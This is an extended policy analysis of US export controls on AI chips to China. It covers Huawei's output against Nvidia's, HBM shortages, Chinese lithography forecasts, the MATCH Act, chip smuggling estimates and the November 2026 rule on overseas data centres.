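Huawei has few ways to make a more powerful chip. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 per cent to the number of transistors per square millimetre, so most of Huawei's planned fourfold improvement by 2028 must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its dies are about twice as dense as Huawei's. It expects to stack two layers of logic in its Feynman chip in 2028, which would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of package, against 137 million for Huawei's best Ascend chip. These improvements multiply one another, so Nvidia gains more from a bigger package than Huawei does.

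The ninefold advantage in computing per gigabyte depends partly on a guess about how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Epoch AI expects this Nvidia chip to dominate in 2028 and assumes it will have 256 gigabytes. Early reports gave it a terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce everywhere. If Nvidia put more memory in each chip, it could make fewer chips from the same supply of HBM, and its total output would be lower. Epoch AI allows for this in its uncertainty ranges, and even at their extremes Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much computing as Huawei could with Chinese HBM.

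Huawei is trying to solve the density problem by stacking logic dies vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. The Ascend will take longer because its dies are larger, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, but at the same defect rate only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the large ones, before counting bonding failures.

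Export controls restrict die stacking much less than they restrict lithography. They do not cover most of the machines that align and bond the dies, and China has decades of experience in packaging. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. Huawei aims to match the density of a much more advanced process by 2031. If it succeeds, the controls will have only delayed the improvement. But by the time Huawei's first stacked Ascend appears, Nvidia should have been stacking denser dies for about two years.

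### How a forecast from 2025 turned out

Patel and colleagues identified HBM as Huawei's main constraint in September 2025, when many observers were still looking mostly at SMIC's factories. They estimated that China could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. They therefore expected Huawei to make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025 without smuggling, and doubted that it could make one million without more foreign memory.

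This forecast has held up well on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is close to it, and those chips carry less memory than the 910C, so Chinese HBM production may even have fallen short of the forecast. However, the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for CXMT's production figures.

The forecast for Huawei as a whole was much too low. Its production has nearly doubled instead of falling, mainly because it designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale. They may still be right about the 950PR's usefulness, but they underestimated how quickly a company that lacks one component can redesign its product around another. Anyone who forecasts the effect of a chokepoint on a large industrial country could make the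 same mistake.

Their analysis also helps show how much of Huawei's shortfall the controls caused, which the comparison with Nvidia leaves open. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies that Chinese factories could produce. At 0.8 of an H100 each, those chips would have equalled about four million H100s, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei would still have been well behind Nvidia, but it would have produced more than four times the computing power that Epoch AI now expects.

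For finished chips, McGuire similarly estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these sales would have added more than three times Huawei's output for the year. Both calculations are hypothetical, and the first assumes that no other part would have run short. They still suggest that the controls have deprived China of several times as much computing power as Huawei produces, which is better evidence that denial can hold China back than how far Huawei trails Nvidia.

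### What the comparison leaves out

China has other AI chipmakers besides Huawei. Cambricon, a smaller rival, hopes to make half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But it needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei, so its chips partly replace Huawei's instead of adding to them. Epoch AI assumes that about a third of CXMT's HBM goes to other Chinese firms by 2028. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, all Chinese designers together would produce about one and a half times Huawei's output from Chinese HBM, or 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's. On the American side, McGuire estimates that Google's AI chips added computing power equal to about a third of Nvidia's output in 2025, so counting every company would probably increase the American lead.

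Huawei's large systems are a stronger reason to think the H100-equivalent count understates its position. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192. Based on rated speeds, one SuperPoD has about 17 times the computing power of a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s, but it uses 114 times as many chips.

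Huawei cannot give all 8,192 chips full-speed connections to one another. It groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data travelling between distant chips must share the links with other traffic. The system therefore works best when software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips. Some popular model designs suit it well, such as "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many specialised parts, and Huawei can spread those parts over many weak chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but says that Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well they perform.

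Linking chips helps Huawei use more of their rated computing power, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei has. McGuire calculates that even with generous production figures, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks. A few hundred SuperPoDs could still matter a great deal if a government gave them all to one project.

The count also leaves out Huawei's immature software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists weak software and chip manufacturing as China's two main bottlenecks. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the Ascend 910C delivers only 60 per cent of an H100's performance, although it is rated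 at about 80 per cent.

The controls may help Huawei fix its software problems, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults that its engineers can correct. But even if software were the only reason for the 910C's poor performance, fixing it completely would raise the chip's useful output by only a third, and Huawei's output would still be far below Nvidia's.

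The choice of measure makes more difference. Total arithmetic is a good guide to training, but memory speed matters more when a chip runs a trained model to produce answers. The 950DT has a seventh of a B300's arithmetic speed but half its memory speed. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output measured by memory speed would be 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028, about three times the percentage by arithmetic in both years. A large holdout might therefore find it easier to run AI systems widely than to train the most advanced ones.

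### How long the lead has to last

Supporters of denial need it to hold China back only for a time. Amodei wrote in January 2025, after DeepSeek had trained a capable model cheaply, that AI smarter than almost all humans would require "millions of chips" and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected cheaper training to change little, because developers spend the savings on training better models. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies would be alone in having such AI for a while, and could extend their lead by using it to develop still better AI.

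"Millions of chips" is a loose threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made 2.3 million across 2025 and 2026, though Amodei clearly had more powerful chips in mind. The argument depends more on timing. Amodei wrote in 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's chips will trail by three or four years until at least 2030 supports the claim that China is behind, but production figures can't confirm his forecast of when the critical period will fall.

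Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* extends the argument to a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to outsiders, which would make membership steadily more attractive. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join, and thinks the coalition could contain the countries that refused.

This plan assumes that the coalition keeps advancing. If the members of an agreement stopped, Huawei could get much closer to them. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 is between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia sells in 2026.

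## The case that a large economy will build its own supply

Critics of the controls can accept that Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does and still argue that a large economy will eventually stop needing foreign suppliers, at which point a ban has no effect. When its companies cannot buy foreign chips and tools, they have to buy from one another, which gives domestic makers the customers, money and practice they lacked. China has an industry that could gain from a ban in this way, but a small haven does not.

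### How a ban creates a market

*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in the policy journal American Affairs, gives a detailed version of this argument. Before the October 2022 export controls, Chinese chipmakers did not want to risk their production on domestic tools when they could buy better foreign ones. Chinese toolmakers therefore struggled to get their machines into leading factories, where they could have found and fixed the faults. The controls "added rocket fuel" to the toolmakers' efforts, because chipmakers that had lost American suppliers now had to try domestic ones.

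Naura and AMEC, two Chinese makers of etching machines and other chipmaking tools, replaced American suppliers at SMIC and at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Experience on production lines then helped them improve designs they had copied. YMTC has had no American tools or servicing since 2022, and now has an advanced production line that uses only Chinese machines. Memory chips are somewhat easier to make than logic chips, and American Affairs predicts that toolmakers will apply what they learn from memory to logic.

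The state provides money as well as customers. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A newer fund for advanced industries could raise up to a trillion yuan and wait 15 to 20 years for returns. Huawei, which has strong government backing, has recruited engineers from across the industry. American Affairs predicts that by 2028, half the tools in every new Chinese chip factory could be made in China, even without government support.

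Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a similar argument about chips, saying that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In China, an industry analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) expects foreign restrictions to create opportunities for local foundries, toolmakers and materials suppliers. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but people outside the industry agree with him, including Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project. Mueller's view, as summarized by the magazine that published his *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, is that the United States "is building the very rival it fears".

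Mueller also points out that Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Beijing therefore helped create the captive market, and might have created one even without Washington's controls.

### What Chinese factories buy

Chinese chip factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The figures come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The government had aimed for 30 per cent. The domestic share passed 40 per cent for machines that etch and deposit material and reached 25 per cent for measuring tools. It was only 18 per cent for lithography, where the domestic tools were mostly for older processes and packaging.

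Other counts are lower. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives a domestic share of 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2025. This figure and the higher one probably use different definitions, because otherwise the share in the other three quarters would have had to average about 40 per cent. For 2023, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* puts the share at 9.6 per cent and cites another estimate of 15 per cent. The share appears to have risen rapidly, but by how much is uncertain.

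Part of the rise in the domestic share may reflect a fall in foreign purchases. Chinese factories had rushed to buy foreign tools before new controls could stop them, and their total spending on equipment fell in 2025 after reaching a record $49.5 billion in 2024. But domestic makers also sold more. Naura, now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment, had more than four times as much revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 as in all of 2020.

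Since the end of 2025, Chinese officials have also expected chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers. Tom's Hardware describes this as a mandate, while American Affairs describes it as probably unwritten guidance. Officials typically reject proposals that fall below half but give considerable leeway to advanced factories, which may not be able to get enough suitable Chinese tools. The rule therefore has the least effect on the factories that make AI chips.

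Chinese chipmakers are growing too. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 6.1 per cent from the previous quarter. CXMT's revenue was $17.8 billion, about seven times that of a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* in the state-run Global Times. CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity and better production, but also higher memory prices during a worldwide shortage. The shortage would have enriched CXMT with or without the controls, but the company can now spend that money on domestic tools and high-bandwidth memory.

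Nvidia's share of AI chip sales to Chinese data centres fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to figures Zhang takes from the research firm IDC. Chinese makers' share is much smaller on these figures than in TrendForce's forecast of nearly 90 per cent for high-end chips, but IDC and TrendForce may be counting different products. On either count, Chinese chip designers have gained customers that Nvidia once served.

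A captive market helps only companies that can supply it. After Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The new rules also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. One of them, Biren, said it had already switched to domestic or in-house alternatives. But its shares and those of two competitors fell to their lowest levels since listing, Yicai Global reports. Investors apparently worried more about the companies' access to manufacturing than about demand for their chips.

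### How controls affected Chinese research

Sales figures don't measure how much the controls contributed to this growth. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had proposed to restrict 77 types of product but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the 59 restricted types with firms that had imported only the 18 that were dropped.

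The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The firms increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent, both relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted goods, which fits the captive-market argument well.

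However, the suppliers started from almost nothing. They filed about one related application a year for every 50 firms before the rule, and about one for every 11 afterwards. The affected importers' sales also fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison group. When the economists matched similar firms more closely, the increase in patents was still statistically significant, but the increase in research spending was not. Their data end in 2013, and the 2007 rule was one country's restriction on a scattered set of products, so the results may not carry over to an attempt by several countries to block a whole stage of chipmaking.

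Studies of the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply, give less support to the argument:

- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that the share of resources going to research rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after a listing, but that innovation hardly changed or fell.
- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, find no increase in research spending among sanctioned firms between 2015 and 2022.
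- Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, find that sanctions in particular fields reduced patenting by Chinese firms with American collaborators. Firms that already had many patents suffered less.
- Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, find that controls hurt innovation at first but push firms to spend more on their own research in the long run.

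A listed firm loses parts and partners, while its domestic suppliers may gain a customer. A study that follows only the listed firms can therefore miss that gain, which matters most to the critics' argument. Liu and colleagues looked at suppliers separately, so their study is the most relevant of these despite its age. But patents measure whether firms are trying new ideas, and a toolmaker also has to build a machine that works reliably in a factory.

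### Forecasting lithography from ASML's history

Lithography machines are the hardest tools for China to replace. Each of ASML's EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. It also has 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV, which print smaller patterns by placing a layer of water above the wafer.

Chipmakers name each process generation by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. Immersion DUV machines can reach about 7 nm with the repeated exposures that SMIC uses. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm.

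In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which forecasts when China will catch up in these machines. It covers two milestones. The first is large-scale commercial use of Chinese DUV machines capable of 7 nm production, which would let China make many more AI chips. The second is large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm production, which would let it make better ones.

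The group used two methods, both of which assume that China will take as long as others did. The first starts from the year China began and adds the time the world's chip industry took to develop the technology. The second finds the ASML machine most like China's best current one and adds the time ASML and its customers needed from there. Each method gives an early and a late date, depending on which events mark the start and the finish.

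| Milestone | Method | Time others took | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, 7 nm | Whole industry, early | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, 7 nm | Whole industry, late | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, 7 nm | Matching machine, early | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, 7 nm | Matching machine, late | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Whole industry, early | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015 | 2038 |
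| EUV, 5 nm | Whole industry, late | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Matching machine, early | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Matching machine, late | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2039 |

The results for DUV cluster around 2035. Those for EUV are more spread out, and the group recommends the late 2030s as a starting point for forecasts. It thinks anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

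These are simple calculations based almost entirely on one company. Some of the time ASML took may also reflect when its customers wanted a new process rather than how long the engineering took. For example, ASML shipped a 7 nm-capable DUV machine in 2015, three years before TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm, whereas Chinese chipmakers want such machines now.

China could move faster than ASML for other reasons. It knows which designs worked, so it can avoid ASML's dead ends, such as the attempt to make EUV light from xenon before the company settled on tin. China has hired former ASML engineers, hacked the company and bought second-hand parts. Its government will also fund research that ASML's suppliers would not have funded without a business case. AI systems could also help engineers, which the AI Futures Project regards as a large source of uncertainty.

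Other differences could slow China down. ASML developed EUV alongside TSMC, Intel and Samsung, while SMIC has less experience and prefers ASML's machines when it can get them. China's parts suppliers are also weaker than ASML's were. Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive material that immersion DUV machines need (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). A Chinese lithography machine could therefore still depend on foreign chemicals.

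Some experts expect faster progress than the AI Futures Project does. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. His EUV prediction may be compatible with the group's dates, since ASML had such machines for 13 years before commercial production began.

### The machines of July 2026

In late July 2026, news reports said China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The first machines were for the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported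 within days that Aishengna had already delivered five.

ASML's shares fell by about 8 per cent on the news. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, contrasted the machines with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which was barely a month old, as if they had made it out of date.

But the forecast is about large-scale commercial production at 7 nm. Aishengna's machines are designed for 28 nm in a single exposure, and the chipmakers are still testing them. Nobody has published how many wafers the machines can process per hour or how accurately they align one layer with the next. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making "a handful" of machines is different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of production runs.

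The AI Futures Project had also accounted for much of this progress. Its forecast started from the 28 nm prototype built by Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company from which Aishengna has absorbed engineers. The group knew that mass production might begin in 2027 and expected that year's machine to resemble a 2009 ASML model. ASML shipped its 7 nm-capable machine six years after that model, and TSMC began production three years later. Adding six and nine years to 2027 gives the forecast's dates of 2033 and 2036. If Aishengna's first machines already match the 2009 model, China is a year ahead of the forecast, and the range becomes 2032 to 2035.

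The reports therefore do not refute the forecast, but placing machines with three large chipmakers is a step toward adoption. The group considers adoption one of the most valuable signs of progress, because toolmakers learn most from machines that process real wafers. Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese machines before 2030 would show that the forecast was badly wrong.

Low production volume is another obstacle. Aishengna's five machines are less than 4 per cent of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML supplies in a typical year. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so even the 20 planned for 2027 would replace less than half of annual imports. Aishengna also still imports many critical components from Japan, which could stop selling them.

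### An EUV prototype that has made no chips

China's EUV effort is much further from commercial use. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produces EUV light but had not yet printed a pattern on a wafer. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and the knowledge of former ASML engineers. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

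Chinese researchers are also working on better light sources, but these fall well short of what a factory needs. One team has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. The start-up Langdao Silex has shown another prototype and promises to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts interviewed for Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, thinks Beijing may publicise prototypes partly to persuade other countries that their restrictions are pointless.

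A chipmaker needs more than the light source. EUV machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and contamination quickly spoils the mirrors. The masks that carry the circuit pattern must have almost no defects, and American Affairs found no Chinese supplier of the most advanced machines for writing them.

American Affairs nevertheless describes a best case in which Huawei and its partners begin making small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027. This scenario depends on unverified reports that the toolmaker SiCarrier has had a working prototype since early 2025. Even if the reports are right, small numbers of chips would not meet the AI Futures Project's milestone. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC didn't begin commercial 5 nm production with EUV until 2020.

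### How much of the effort the controls caused

Gregory Allen argues in the 2024 CSIS analysis that China decided to replace foreign tools long before the recent controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew rapidly both before and after the controls began, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the machines that make them, without any American export controls to prompt it.

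Allen accepts that the controls made China more determined. In April 2018 Washington restricted chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The following year YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from YMTC's supply chain, although no significant controls yet applied to YMTC. But Allen distinguishes wanting to replace foreign tools from being able to. Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American parts and expert advice until October 2022, when new controls took much of that help away.

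The 2015 roadmap provides a rough test of both sides' arguments. Its target was for Chinese makers to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes by 2020, yet in 2023 they supplied at most about 15 per cent of all the chipmaking equipment bought in China. Targets and subsidies alone had not persuaded chipmakers to buy many domestic tools. The large rise came only after the controls had removed some of the alternatives, which supports the critics.

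China's record against its lithography targets supports Allen. Its first immersion DUV machines reached factories for testing around 2025, and small-scale production began in 2026, slightly missing a deadline China set before the controls existed. Its EUV effort looks likely to miss the 2030 deadline too. There is little sign that the controls sped up China's lithography, though it might have been even later without them. The controls seem to have helped Chinese companies most with tools those companies could already nearly make.

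Allen thinks no change in American or allied policy would now persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools. If he is right, members of an AI agreement could not end a large holdout's chip programme by promising to resume sales. They would have to plan for its domestic supply to grow, whether or not their restrictions had prompted that growth.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would tighten the controls on lithography. It would ban selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. If they refused, the United States could extend its own controls to their equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

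The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML says the bill would backfire by speeding up Chinese toolmaking, and the Dutch government opposes it as an intrusion on its right to set its own export policy. Supporters planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but Congress may put it off until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

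The ban on servicing could hurt SMIC sooner than the ban on sales. American Affairs estimates that SMIC already has enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. Chinese factories have been preparing to maintain such machines with independent engineers and parts from unofficial dealers, so production might decline gradually instead of stopping.

Allen's analysis predates the bill but supports its logic. He argues that half measures still push China to replace foreign tools, so they have most of the drawbacks of strict controls but few of the benefits. While ASML keeps selling, China can expand its factories and take machines apart to learn how they work. ASML's objection is also plausible, because Chinese chipmakers would have much more reason to help Aishengna improve its machines if they could no longer buy or maintain ASML's.

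Aishengna could not replace those machines quickly at 20 a year, so the Act would probably reduce China's chip production for several years but also end its need for ASML's DUV machines sooner. Members of an agreement might accept that trade-off if they needed to slow a holdout only until the early 2030s. If they needed to slow it for longer, they would have to assume that it would by then be making its own DUV machines.

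## How much computing reaches China through other countries

Chinese companies can use much more computing power than Chinese-made chips provide. They stockpiled American chips before bans took effect, bought smuggled ones, received a few under licence and rented many more in foreign data centres. Critics of export controls see this as proof that nobody can keep chips from a rich and determined buyer. Supporters reply that the United States has never fully tried, because it left some of these channels open on purpose.

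The members of an AI agreement could close a channel that Washington chose to leave open, but they would still have to deal with smugglers.

### The size of each channel

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power had entered China by the end of 2025. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 between its launch in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025, which gave them about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers brought in about three times as much computing power.

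Kok and colleagues cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies would have rented access to about one million H100-equivalents in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. The think tank made this projection before the United States restricted remote access in November 2026.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
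| H20 chips bought before the ban | about 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | about 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | up to the end of 2025 |
| Chips approved for sale under licence | about 880,000 if all were H200s, but few arrived | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Computing rented abroad | about 1 million | in use at the end of 2026 |
| Huawei's production, for comparison | about 880,000 | 2026 |

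By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total to roughly 1.9 million, and H20s and smuggled chips together made up nearly half of it. Even domestic production still relied on stockpiles of foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had bought before the controls.

Buyers can switch between channels, so closing both would not necessarily have halved China's computing power. Smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China while the H20 ban was in force, from April to July 2025. Demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when Washington lifted the ban.

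Chinese companies were adding computing power faster by renting it overseas than China could by making its own chips. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the share at a quarter. If overseas computing had grown as the institute projected, it would have added 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about twice what Huawei makes in 2026.

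Even with all these channels, Chinese companies remain well behind American ones in computing power. Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is twice the computing power that Chinese companies were expected to be renting abroad at the end of the year.

### How uncertain the smuggling figure is

Public allegations of chips reaching China through other countries add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

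Epoch AI's higher estimate accounts for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It also makes a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and the amounts they handle. The two approaches give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI combines into an overall figure of 660,000.

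In an earlier study, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). Epoch AI's estimate for that year, 169,000 chips, falls within this range. But Epoch AI based part of its model on the think tank's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

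Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and even that would weaken the case for denying chips. Investigators have since broken up several large operations, and Epoch AI does not know whether the growth has continued. If the low end of its range is right, investigators already know about most of the smuggling. If the high end is right, more than half of the computing power in China at the end of 2025 had been smuggled in, and the ban on finished chips would have largely failed.

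### The rule of November 2026

American law banned smuggling chips into China but generally let Chinese companies rent computing abroad, so a company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could use the same chips in Malaysia. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau said that legitimate operators of existing data centres did not have to stop their work (BIS, 2026).

Washington changed course six months later. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the computing power is for companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or for their foreign subsidiaries.

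The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Running at a third of their rated speed, that many chips would take more than six years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers large training projects but not small customers.

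Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as one if they share work over a network. The rule also covers chips already delivered if the operator later starts using them for Chinese customers. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Washington thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt.

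Other changes affect foundries and packaging companies, which must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some ways of showing this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. That should make it harder to repeat Huawei's use of a shell company to get dies from TSMC.

The rule's main weakness is that it controls the delivery of chips and not the renting of access to them, as ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) points out. Operators who want more American chips have good reason to obey, but those who already have enough have much less to lose. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license the renting directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026,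 but the Senate has not yet done so.

### Early effects

The rule affected business within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access to computing could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

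Companies that lose rented computing will have trouble replacing it at home. SMIC is already running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, thinks the large technology companies will cope best because they own data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals.

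These are warnings and paused deals from the rule's first weeks, and nobody has yet measured how much computing Chinese companies have lost. But Tencent and Alibaba's strong reaction to losing rented chips is some of the best evidence that denial had not been fully tried, because the loss should have troubled them less if the earlier controls had already failed.

### Megaspeed and what a supplier knows

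Renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart, as in the case of Megaspeed. It provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and US officials suspect that it also passed Nvidia chips on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for are mostly from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation and have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

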